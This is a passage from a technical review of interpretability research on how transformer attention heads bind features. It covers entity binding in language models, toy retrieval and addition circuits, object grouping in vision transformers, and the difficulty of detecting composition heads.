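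| Information in the copied vector | Predicted answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The second group | jam | Joe and jam are second in the text about Tim |
| The name "Ann" | ale | Ann loves ale in the text about Tim |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie | "Pie" was the answer in the text about Ann |
| Nothing the model uses | tea | The question is still about Tim |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, which suggests that the model represented the position only roughly. Padding the shorter lists to the same length hardly changed these results, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. This explains why a single label for each pair worked so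 well in Feng and Steinhardt's texts, which had only two or three pairs.

In the middle of a list, whether the model relies on the lexical or the reflexive mechanism depends on where the answer comes within its group. For the question "What does Tim love?", the position of "tea" can contain a record of "Tim", and the lexical mechanism can match the name in the question to that record. This is impossible for "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes first and its position has no access to "tea". The reflexive mechanism instead uses a pointer to "Tim", which the position of "tea" can contain. The word "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer, and the last token uses it to find the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its group and the reflexive one dominated when it came first. Both contributed when the answer was the middle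 of three entities.

To check whether a vector that makes the model answer "pie" contains the word itself or a pointer to it, the researchers used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. If the vector contained the word, copying it from the second text into the model's run on the first should have made the model say "cod", but it did not. When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model did say "cod".

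They summarised the results in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and each of the other two terms affects only one group. When fitted to Gemma 2 2B, the formula gave answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Removing the lexical term made almost no difference when the answer came first in its group but lowered the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75 when it came last. The 95% agreement reported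 in the abstract is the 0.95 similarity, not the share of individual answers predicted correctly. The researchers fitted the formula to probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of groups.

### What one entity's position contains about another

The lexical mechanism requires a record of one entity to reach the position of another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for this in Gemma 2 2B using two texts. In the first, a pen is in box A and a ball is in box Q. In the second, the pen and ball are swapped, but A still comes before Q. The researchers copied the activations at "A" and "Q" from the second text into the first and asked the model which box the ball was in. The order of the boxes was the same, so only information about the objects could change the answer from Q to A. The copied activations redirected the model's answers about as successfully as patching the last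 token did.

So the position of "A" contained the identity of the object in the box. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps could also have carried over the wrong name without affecting the answer, because the order label was enough to determine it in a text with two pairs.

The researchers also blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how information reached the answer. When they stopped the last token in layers 11 to 16 from attending to the entity named in the question, accuracy in the box task fell from 98% to 37%. Some of the information had moved to the next token, and blocking that copying as well reduced accuracy to 6%.

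They then blocked attention from the entity in the question to the entities in the text. For a question such as "What is in Box Q?", blocking attention in layers 8 to 12 from the "Q" in the question to the earlier "Q" and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%, because the model needs this step to retrieve the pointer. For "Which box is the ball in?", blocking attention from "ball" to every entity in the text, in all layers, left accuracy at 90%, because the word "ball" already contains the information the lexical mechanism needs to find a match.

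The box's position resembles that of "urs" in the induction example. It contains "ball" as the record to match and "A" as the identity to copy. The head that moves "ball" therefore fits the broad definition of a composition head, but the model does not need an MLP feature for "ball in box A".

Longer texts weaken this lookup. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences without entities between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one became less precise. They suggest that this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

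### An address and a payload

A small network makes it easier to see how a model builds such a record. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer, attention-only transformer trained to retrieve facts. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project write-up, gives further details of what appears to be the same model. It has two heads per layer and reads five to eight facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. In ordinary words, "Alice lives-in Paris," could be one such fact. The input then gives a relation and an entity, and the model returns the matching second entity with 100% accuracy.

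The question reverses the order, with "lives-in Alice" instead of "Alice lives-in". The researchers chose this order to keep the model from merely continuing a repeated sequence, as an ordinary induction head would. The circuit still turned out to resemble induction:

1. In layer 0, one head gathers "Alice" and "lives-in" at the comma. Together they form an address for the fact.
2. The other head in layer 0 copies "Paris" to the same comma. This is the payload.
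3. The address head also gathers "lives-in" and "Alice" from the question at the final question mark.
4. In layer 1, the heads at the question mark match the address from the question against those at the commas, attend to the right comma and copy "Paris" to the output.

Linear classifiers could read the full address from the output of the first head and the payload from the output of the second, both with 100% accuracy. They could not read the payload from the first head at all. The address is close to a plain sum:

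$$\text{address}(E, R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R$$

Here $\mu$ is a shared average, and $u_E$ and $v_R$ are vectors for the entity and the relation. This formula explained 99.8% of the variance between the average addresses of 1,000 pairs.

A sum is enough because layer 1 can combine the entity and relation matches. If layer 1 compares entities with entities and relations with relations, and each match raises the score, then "Alice lives-in Paris" gets two increases for the question "lives-in Alice", while "Alice works-in London" and "Bob lives-in Rome" get one each. The softmax then gives the most weight to the double match, as it does in D'Angelo and colleagues' induction head. In this model, the heads in layer 1 gave the correct comma the highest score in every test prompt.

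The circuit uses all three kinds of head composition, because the output of layer 0 supplies the keys, queries and values of layer 1. To test whether the address controls the choice, the researchers gave a wrong fact the address of the right one, and the model then scored the two answers about equally. When they also corrupted the right fact's address, the model gave the wrong answer, and the average difference between the two scores changed from 24.46 in favour of the right answer to 24.49 in favour of the wrong one.

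The address head is the clearest example so far of a single head that meets the broad definition. It brings features from two tokens to a third position, and a later layer needs both to choose the right fact.

The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders to see whether the usual search for features would reveal this circuit. They scored each feature by F1, which measures how accurately it identifies something and has a maximum of 1. At the output of the address head, the best features averaged 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. After layer 0, the best features scored 0.958 for payloads but only 0.195 for complete addresses, although a linear classifier could still read the address perfectly.

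The project write-up links this result to the "dark matter" that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, but does not call it a full example. The low score for complete addresses is not surprising, because an address that is a sum of two vectors has no separate direction for each pair. The autoencoder also had only 1,024 features, too few to give one to each of the 1,000 addresses and 100 payloads. Its imperfect recovery of the entities and relations is better evidence that it missed something. In other cases, the information may be in how active a feature is. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports features in the toy model that records order by magnitude whose values, and not only whether they were active, corresponded to the order of two tokens.

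### Variables that feed an addition

Retrieving a city requires the model to copy one thing, but in *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer to retrieve two things and combine them. A typical input assigns numbers to letters, such as c = 1, f = 17 and a = 42, and then gives a sum to compute, such as f + 19. The model adds modulo 59, subtracting 59 from any sum of 59 or more. It has two layers with one head each, and an MLP only in the second layer.

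In the first layer, the head at "17" attends to the letter before it, so the number carries a record of "f". The same head brings "f" and "19" from the question to the final equals sign. In the second layer, the head at the equals sign matches "f" to the record at "17". It attends to both 17 and 19 and adds them to the stream in transformed form. Exoo and colleagues found that the MLP's input was almost exactly

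$$W_{OV}\,x_{17} + W_{OV}\,x_{19}$$

Here $W_{OV}$ belongs to the second head, and $x_{17}$ and $x_{19}$ are the vectors for the two numbers. The input to the MLP was also nearly the same when the question gave both numbers directly, so the MLP can use one procedure for both kinds of question. Exoo and colleagues isolated this part of the network and tested it on every possible pair of numbers. It added 99.94% of them correctly.

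Because the parts are separate, the model can handle new combinations. Exoo and colleagues withheld every form of about 30% of the number pairs from training, and the model added those pairs with 99.4% accuracy. It scored 99.6% when letters appeared in positions in the sum that they had never occupied during training.

Modular addition requires the MLP to use both numbers jointly. Let $F$ be 1 if the model answers 36 and 0 otherwise. Both 17 + 19 and 18 + 18 give 36, while 17 + 18 and 18 + 19 do not. The interaction is

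$$I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$$

Separate contributions from the two numbers cannot produce this pattern, for the same reason that they cannot solve the red-up and blue-down puzzle. The model has to combine the numbers, and the MLP does this at the position where the second-layer head brings them together, so the head meets even the narrower definition of a composition head. The head's sum does not preserve the order of the numbers, which doesn't matter for addition, but the model would have to keep them distinct for subtraction.

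This is evidence about what training can produce, but not about what large language models do. Exoo and colleagues analysed a single training run in detail, and their network had only one MLP that could do the addition.

### Features fetched on demand

None of these circuits needs a complete representation of an object, with all its features at one position. *Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations* (2025) reports evidence that a language model can do without one. The model reads a text such as "the table is small and orange and the phone is green and big" and has to name the colour of the phone. The study found a small set of heads in the upper layers that search for the feature the question asks about and copy it, so the model does not have to merge the phone's features first, for example at the position of "big". Interventions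 showed that these heads were necessary and sufficient for the task.

This is strong evidence that binding does not always require composition heads, because it is causal and concerns a trained language model. It is also consistent with the results of Feng and Steinhardt's swaps, in which the model could use a country without any merged fact about the person who lived there.

The heads in the upper layers still have to choose "green" over "orange", so the model must have some way to link the phone to its colour. Earlier heads might have copied "phone" to the position of "green", as the lexical mechanism requires. The model could also use an order label, or find the phone first and then look for a colour nearby. Of these methods, only copying would bring the object's features together, and only to a small extent. Finding the heads that retrieve the answer does not show which method the model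 used.

The task also doesn't require the model to join "green" and "big", because each question is about only one feature. The result on objects comes from one language model and one kind of question, and Feng and Steinhardt's multiple-choice case shows that the answer can differ between tasks. A harder question would be whether anything in the text is both green and big. A text with a green, big phone and an orange, small table contains the same words as one with a green, small phone and an orange, big table, but only the first should get a "yes".

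A model could answer this by merging the features of each object as it reads. It could also find the owner of "green" and the owner of "big" after the question arrives, bring both to the last token and compare them there. The second method would still need heads that gather information for joint use, but they would act at the question rather than at the objects. Similarly, the head in Exoo and colleagues' model brings two numbers together only at the equals sign.

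## Joining image patches into objects

An image model, like a language model, can either merge an object's features at one position or leave them on separate patches and mark those patches as belonging to the same object. Most of the published evidence from vision transformers is about marking patches rather than the merging that Goldfarb's hypothesis describes.

Goldfarb examined a ViT-B/32, which divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 patches, each 32 by 32 pixels. The network adds a class token, an extra position with no patch of its own, and uses the vector there to predict what the picture contains. Each patch can attend to every other patch in any layer.

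The random-token test for induction heads does not work on image patches. A patch has up to eight neighbours, and none of them is the next patch in the way that one token follows another. The network also has no list of possible patches to score, so the test cannot measure copying.

### What the attention maps show

Goldfarb's evidence is a printout of the network's attention maps for one photograph of a car or truck. In the early layers, many maps have bright bands near the diagonal. With the patches listed row by row, a patch's left and right neighbours are one place away and those above and below are seven places away, so a head that attends to nearby patches produces these bands. The bands fade from about layer 8 or 9 of 12, where attention spreads over the whole picture.

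This fits the hypothesis, which predicts that early heads attend to a patch's surroundings and that the network needs such heads less once it has combined the patches. But the maps do not show whether these heads copy colours, edges or positions. The global heads in the last layers are not the predicted composition heads, because a head that collects features from eight adjacent patches would have a local map.

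Local attention also lets information spread beyond neighbouring patches over several layers. If every head attended only to a patch and its eight neighbours, the central patch could receive information from 9 patches after one layer, 25 after two and all 49 after three. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) tested this effect in video transformers by ranking heads by average attention distance and keeping only the shorter-range or the longer-range half. In early layers, a disturbance at one position affected distant positions more with the longer-range half, but in deeper layers the effect gradually became larger with the shorter-range half.

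Heads differ in what they attend to as well as how far away it is. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that some heads attend mostly to foreground objects and others mostly to the background. These attention maps also don't show what the heads write to the residual stream.

Goldfarb's hypothesis therefore needs separate evidence for each of its three claims: that the network marks certain patches as belonging together, that it merges their features at one position, and that a particular head does the merging.

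### Whether two patches belong to the same object

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision transformers mark which patches belong together. They trained classifiers called probes to tell from the vectors of two patches whether the patches are part of the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. The images came from ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with outlined objects.

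A linear probe is a poor fit for this task, because it gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. As in the red-up and blue-down puzzle, such a sum cannot separate matching pairs, such as two car patches or two boat patches, from a mixed pair. A quadratic probe avoids this problem by multiplying features of one patch with features of the other:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

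Here $x$ and $y$ are the two vectors, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The product $x^\top W y$ has the same form as an attention score, so a head could in principle compute it. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. It was also more accurate than probes that first assigned each patch to an object or a class and then compared the assignments.

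Accuracy depended on how the model had been trained. Answering "different" every time gives 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects.

| Model | How it learns | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Gives matching outputs for different views of a picture, without labels | 90.2% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Predicts labels for pictures | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Matches pictures with captions | 82.9% |
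| MAE ViT-L | Fills in hidden patches | 76.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model acquires binding only under some kinds of training, since MAE (a masked autoencoder) barely beats the baseline. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) casts doubt on this. It trained the same type of probe on a smaller MAE model, using artificial pictures of two identical blobs, and the probe reached 99.0%. The blobs are much simpler than real scenes, but MAE's vectors evidently can contain binding information.

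Identical objects are a harder test because their patches look the same. Li and colleagues prove that attention would give two identical patches identical outputs if they also had the same position vector, so the network has to use position to separate them. In a picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the probe's output for DINOv2-Large followed surface appearance in the early layers and individual objects in the middle layers, then increasingly grouped all the red cars together in later layers.

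To find out how the model stores this information, they assumed that each patch's vector is the sum of a feature part and a binding part, much like the binding IDs in text. They compared four copies of one car. Subtracting the vector of a patch on the first car from the vector of the matching patch on another car should cancel the features and leave the difference in binding. These differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, along only three directions.

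Li and colleagues take this as evidence that IsSameObject occupies a low-dimensional subspace. But the cars also stood in different places, so the subtraction would leave any difference in position too, and position information alone could produce the same clusters.

The evidence that the signal guides attention is weak. In the middle layers, the correlation between the probe's output in one layer and the attention weights in the next was 0.16 to 0.20, which corresponds to 3% to 4% of the variation. This was measured on a simple picture of two cars and a boat. The correlation also doesn't show that changing the signal would change where a head attends.

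They did intervene on the binding part in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, either by shuffling it between patches or by replacing it with its average over each object. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline the objects and measured how well its outlines overlapped with the correct ones:

| Binding part | Overlap for kinds of object | Overlap for individual objects | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
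| Unchanged | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Shuffled between all patches | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Half original, half object average | 44.9% | 36.4% | – |
| Object average only | 43.6% | 37.0% | – |

Shuffling this part makes the outlines worse and raises the loss the model was trained to minimise, so the part matters. But it contains whatever the probe reads, which may include class and position. Li and colleagues do not compare this with shuffling another part of similar size, and they acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

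### How far the signal reaches

A high average accuracy can hide failures on distant patches, because two patches of one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output for patches of the same object changes with their distance $d$. It fell with distance and then levelled off:

$$P(\text{same object} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

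For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches, so the distance-dependent part halves roughly every four patches. In half of the training pairs, both patches came from the same object, so at 0.44 the probe's output is slightly on the wrong side of chance. These figures come from COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects. CLIP showed a similar decay.

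The probe did worst on large objects. On ADE20K, it recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 or more. The distance between patches explains most of this difference. For pairs three to six patches apart, the probability was 0.66 or 0.67 whatever the object's size.

The probe was also about 13 percentage points less likely to recognise two objects as separate if they belonged to the same class, even when the distances matched. A simple comparison of the similarity of the patches' vectors showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The probe grouped a part, such as a handle, with the rest of its object as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole.

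Singal found the decay with three types of probe and concludes that it is a property of the model's representation. But the probes could share a bias. All three were trained on pairs in which nearby patches more often belonged to the same object, so each could have learned to use distance as a clue. Singal does not claim a mechanism but suggests three possible causes: the reach of attention, the encoding of position, and the shapes of objects in the training images.

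### Where the patches of one object attend

A stricter test removes distance as a clue. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of patches on one object with pairs on two objects of the same category, such as two zebras. For every pair on one object, the test included a pair on two objects with the same distance and direction between the patches. Distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on COCO without this matching, but was no better than chance with it.

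They applied the test to eight vision transformers without training a probe. For each kind of measurement, they chose the best layer (and head, where relevant) on one set of pictures and tested it on another. The table gives the AUROC for six of the models.

| Model | Similarity of residual streams | Similarity of values | Attention between the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
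| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.795 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.810 |
| MAE | 0.621 | 0.700 | 0.812 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.648 | 0.779 |
| Supervised | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.648 |

In every model, attention separated individual objects better than the values did. The values at the same heads were better at separating categories. A head can therefore distinguish one zebra from another when choosing where to attend, while the information it copies mainly identifies the category "zebra". MAE has the highest score in the last column, which is further evidence that its poor result with Li and colleagues' probe does not mean it lacks information about objects.

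Patches of one object also tend to attend to the same region, even if they look different. Sabri and colleagues summarise where patch $i$ attends by the average position it reads from, which they call its attention address:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the row and column of patch $j$, and the weights $A_{ij}$ cover only image patches. In one DINOv2 attention head, these two numbers predicted, with an AUROC of 0.935, whether a head and a torso belonged to the same person. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a picture, each had its own address. Moving one zebra shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average and the other zebra's by 1.0.

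They traced part of this behaviour to the head's queries. Averaged over many pictures, the head's keys vary smoothly with position, so a query can favour a region regardless of what it contains. The contribution to the score at row $r$ and column $c$ is approximately

$$F(r,c) = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma r^2 + \delta c^2 + \epsilon rc$$

where the query determines the five coefficients. The terms in $r$ and $c$ tilt attention towards one side of the picture, and the others can create a peak around one object.

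To test whether this part of the query controls the head, they took a patch on one person and gave its query the coefficients from a patch on another. On a scale from −1 (all attention on the first person) to +1 (all on the second), the edit moved the average from −0.50 to +0.22. Random changes of the same size that did not change the coefficients gave an average of −0.49. This is good causal evidence about one head, and the same edit reversed which person got more attention in six of the other seven models. But later heads still attended more to the first person, so the edit did not reassign the patch to another object throughout the network.

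A head that reads from a common region of a zebra could bring features from several patches to each position on the animal. This would meet the first two conditions of the working definition. But Sabri and colleagues measured where heads attend, not what they write or whether later components use it jointly.

Their supervised model is the most similar to Goldfarb's. It was trained the same way but uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. None of its heads stood out, but this isn't strong evidence against his hypothesis, because a head that joins the patches of a single object might still do poorly on a test that requires telling two zebras apart.

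### Heads that follow a contour

The best candidates for the early part of Goldfarb's circuit come from Tartaglini and Lepori, who looked for heads that track a continuous line from one patch to the next. They call these heads Gestalt continuity heads, after Gestalt psychology, which studied how people group what they see.

They first checked whether continuity helps a probe separate two identical blobs placed close together. In a supervised ViT-B/32, which has the same model size and patch size as Goldfarb's network, the probe reached 95.5% accuracy on intact blobs. When they rotated the patches or shuffled them within each blob, it reached at most 83.6%. Breaking the outline therefore lowers the probe's accuracy, but other cues remain.

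To find the heads, they moved the contents of one patch on a blob's edge so that its outline lined up with the neighbouring patches or did not. At each displacement $t$ they measured the attention from those neighbours to the moved patch and compared it with a version in which they had rotated the patch:

$$S(t) = \max\left(1,\; \frac{A_{\text{unrotated}}(t)}{A_{\text{rotated}}(t)}\right)$$

An $S(0)$ of 8 means that the neighbours attend eight times as strongly to the patch when it completes the outline. Both versions contain the same pixels, so neither colour nor distance can explain the difference. Most heads with high scores were in the first four layers, and in the supervised models they clustered in layers 1 and 2. The scores were fairly consistent across blobs, open curves and photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66.

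Tartaglini and Lepori then ablated the five highest-scoring heads before the layer they were probing, replacing the heads' outputs with averages. The probe's accuracy typically fell more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. In at least one layer of each model, this difference was usually larger than when they ablated random sets of heads. Because they highlighted the most selective layer for each model, the result could look stronger than it is. They call it "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

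This result goes further than Goldfarb's attention maps because it connects early local heads to information about objects in later layers. The paper compares the process to detokenization in language models. The probe detects only whether two patches belong together, so it cannot distinguish between two possible mechanisms. A continuity head might bring a neighbouring patch's edge to the current patch, where an MLP joins the two edges into a longer curve. It might equally well pass on a shared label without moving any information about edges.

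### Finding an object by its position

Models that answer questions about pictures need to find the right object. Assouel and colleagues studied how Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, completes captions such as "This is an image with a blue triangle and a". If the other object is a green circle, the model has to determine that the triangle is already in the caption, locate the circle and retrieve its features.

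The researchers first compared the model's vectors at the last word of the caption across many pictures. Around layer 19, these vectors were similar when the missing object was in the same place, and in later layers when it had the same colour and shape. The model therefore seems to find the object's position first, then use it to look up its colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues call the stored position a position ID.

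They used activation patching to find the heads responsible for each step. Suppose the triangle is on the left and the circle on the right:

1. **Position ID heads.** A second picture has the two objects in opposite places, so the missing circle is on the left. The researchers copy a head's output at the last word from the second run into the first. If the head supplies a position, the model now looks on the left of the first picture and answers "blue". If the head supplies the circle's features, the answer remains "green".
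2. **Feature retrieval heads.** In another picture, a red object replaces the green circle in the same place. Copying the output of a head that supplies features should change the answer to "red". Copying a position should change nothing.

They scored each head by how far the patch shifted the model's preference from the original answer $a$ to the predicted one $a^*$:

$$s = \big(M^*[a^*] - M^*[a]\big) - \big(M[a^*] - M[a]\big)$$

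Here $M$ and $M^*$ are the model's scores for possible answers before and after the patch. Position ID heads appeared mainly in layers 18 to 21, and feature retrieval heads mainly in layers 21 to 27. The attention maps fit these roles, since the position ID heads attended to the words for objects already in the caption, and the feature retrieval heads attended to the image patches of the next object.

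In a further test, the researchers asked the model for the colour of one of four objects and changed the keys of the image patches. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two places, added it to the keys of one object's patches and subtracted it from those of another object. From layer 21 onwards, this made the model name the other object's colour in 94% to 99% of cases.

Weak position IDs also explain some of the model's mistakes. Accuracy was 59% with 16 objects that shared many colours and shapes, compared with 79% when the objects were more distinct. Replacing the layer 18 vector at the last word with the average vector for the same target position in the easier pictures raised accuracy to 70%.

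A feature retrieval head moves an object's features to the position where the model needs them, as the heads in the phone-and-table task do. Each object in these pictures covered four patches. The head may gather information from all four, but one might be enough to supply the colour. The experiments patched heads in the language part of the model, after a separate image encoder had processed the picture, so they don't show how the encoder joined the patches. They also cover only one model.

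### The evidence for merging

These studies give good evidence that vision transformers contain information about which patches belong together, and some evidence that particular heads help produce or use it. None identifies a head that merges the patches' features.

A network that classifies a picture from its class token must merge features from many patches at that token. However, many heads may each move some of these features, and the patches' contributions may simply add up, like those of the financial words in a paragraph about banking. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* reports a pattern closer to what Goldfarb proposed, but it concerns a video transformer and does not establish that his pair of heads exists in an image model.

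Circuit discovery might reveal such a pair. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits of attention heads and MLPs in a supervised ViT-B and in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP. They say earlier work on vision models focused on neurons, channels or features and did not trace the connections between heads.

For each kind of object, they compared a photograph with a copy in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. They then swapped the information on one connection at a time for its value from the altered picture, and left the connection out of the circuit if the score for the right class hardly changed. The remaining circuits preserved much of the model's performance and were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods.

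The method cannot confirm Goldfarb's circuit, because it treats all the heads in a layer as a single receiver to keep the search manageable. It can show that an early head's output matters to a later layer, but not which head in that layer uses it, or whether the output enters through the queries, keys or values. The altered picture also removes the whole object. A network would then fail whether it combines features from several patches or adds up separate clues, so this comparison cannot distinguish the two.

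## Why composition heads are harder to find than induction heads

None of the vision studies identified a head that merges patches, but this is weak evidence that such heads don't exist, because researchers have no reliable way to look for them. They can find induction heads with the random-token test, but no test that simple works for composition heads.

### No single input tests for joining

A researcher has to choose a combination, such as "ta" and "ble", before testing whether a model joins it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), a study of copying, shows how much work this adds. The researchers searched four language models for heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy whole words or names. They could find the single-token heads with random tokens, but they needed a list of 1,024 names and other entities to find the others, which they call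 concept induction heads.

They placed an item from the list after some random tokens and then repeated the sequence. Suppose the item is "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output at the token just before the second "waxwing" and copied it into a run on a text whose first half was different. If this made "ax" more likely two tokens later, the head had probably carried information about the whole word, not just "w". When they used random tokens in place of the word, the largest effects were at most a third as large.

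Concept induction heads copy words that earlier components have already joined. A test for the joining has to isolate that earlier step. Busigin and Pinter did this by splitting words that also exist as single tokens. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a similar limit in translation models, where a technique that changes heads' attention needs well-defined relations between tokens.

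Longer and more varied lists would help, but they can only confirm combinations that somebody has thought of. Methods that start from a model's weights or learned features can suggest others, though a researcher still has to interpret each one.

### What an attention map leaves out

A composition head's attention map should show it reading from several tokens, but many heads do this for other reasons. The attention weights can also misrepresent how much each token affects the head's output. Heads often put much of their attention on an attention sink, a token such as the start marker that attracts attention regardless of its content. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a sink with a small value vector has little influence even when it receives a lot of attention.

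Feucht and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector $v_k$ and rescaling:

$$\tilde{A}_{qk} = \frac{A_{qk}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}{\sum_j A_{qj}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the start marker and 10% to each of a word's two pieces. If the marker's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, weighting attention by these lengths changes the shares to about 29% for the marker and 36% for each piece. The head seemed to ignore the word based on raw attention, but now looks like a candidate composition head.

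An attention map can also change without much effect on the model's behaviour. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process both images and text. In those with full attention, when a sink among the image tokens was removed, the attention it had received moved to a sink in the text, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

Another problem is that attention maps show tokens, while heads respond to features. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that often attends between places that don't belong together. They tested it on 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city.

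In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having a laugh. The reason can't be seen from the tokens alone. The text described a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries the median was 0.27, so the mismatch between countries explains part of the original attention but not all of it.

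Even an accurate map of features would not show whether a head uses two tokens jointly. Two tokens with high weights may contribute separately, like the financial words in a paragraph about banking. A head can also attend to one token while its output depends on two. In the red-up and blue-down puzzle, a head attends to "up" only if "blue" is absent, so attention to "up" already indicates that "blue" is absent. Luger and colleagues note that their analysis covers one pair of tokens at a time and would miss logic that depends on competition between tokens. Measuring the interaction $I$ would detect joint use, but it requires four runs and a choice of what to measure.

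### The conjunction may form outside the head

An induction head's output directly raises the score of the next token, so a researcher can check the head's effect by examining that output. A composition head may only move features from several tokens, leaving another component to join them. In the Word Factory experiments, for example, an MLP joined them, so someone who looked for the finished word in the heads' outputs would have found almost nothing.

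Common research tools separate these two steps. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output using a small number of interpretable features. Researchers connect transcoders across layers to trace how a model reaches an answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that this method holds the attention patterns fixed. The method can therefore show how an MLP combines features that have arrived at a position, but not why a head moved them there.

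Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), describe work at Anthropic on covering both steps. One of their approaches added sparse autoencoders for attention outputs to the transcoder method. This showed in which layer and at which position information moved, but they found it less useful than they had expected. They also developed multi-token transcoders, which work on all the positions in a text:

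1. An encoder looks at each position separately and computes how active each feature is there.
2. Each feature moves to other positions according to its own mixture of the attention patterns in one layer of the original model. It can also stay where it is.
3. A decoder turns the features that arrive at a position into a prediction of the layer's output there.

If $f_i(x_k)$ is the activity of feature $i$ at position $k$, and $d_i$ is the direction the decoder writes for that feature, the prediction at position $q$ is, apart from constants,

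$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_i d_i \sum_k \left(\lambda_{i0}\,\mathbf{1}[k=q] + \sum_h \lambda_{ih}\,A^h_{qk}\right) f_i(x_k)$$

The learned numbers $\lambda_{ih}$ set how much the feature relies on each head, and $\lambda_{i0}$ sets how much of it stays in place. Jermyn and colleagues can train this network to predict either the output of the attention heads alone or the residual stream after the whole layer, including the MLP. In the second case, one feature can describe both how attention moves information and some of the MLP's processing.

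This does not fully solve the problem for composition heads. The formula assumes a linear decoder, as in a sparse autoencoder. With the attention patterns fixed, contributions from different positions then add up, so the interaction $I$ between them is zero. A multi-token transcoder of this form could describe how "ta" reaches the position of "ble", but it would need another nonlinear step there to combine the two into "table".

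### Functions that several heads share

Researchers usually search for composition heads one head at a time. This works badly if several heads share the function, as in attention superposition, where each of those heads also takes part in other functions.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for this with multi-token transcoders of 100,000 features, trained on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, and those for induction relied mainly on known induction heads. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed about two to four times as many active features, and its features connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

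This suggests that many functions do not fit into a single head. However, a feature that can mix several attention patterns has more freedom to match the layer's output, so it might do better even if the model does not use those heads as a unit. Jermyn and colleagues call the result a moderate update towards attention superposition and ask readers to treat all the work as preliminary.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error, which suggests that the layers share features. But both layers read from a residual stream that keeps much of its content, so the joint autoencoder could need fewer active features even if the heads did unrelated work.

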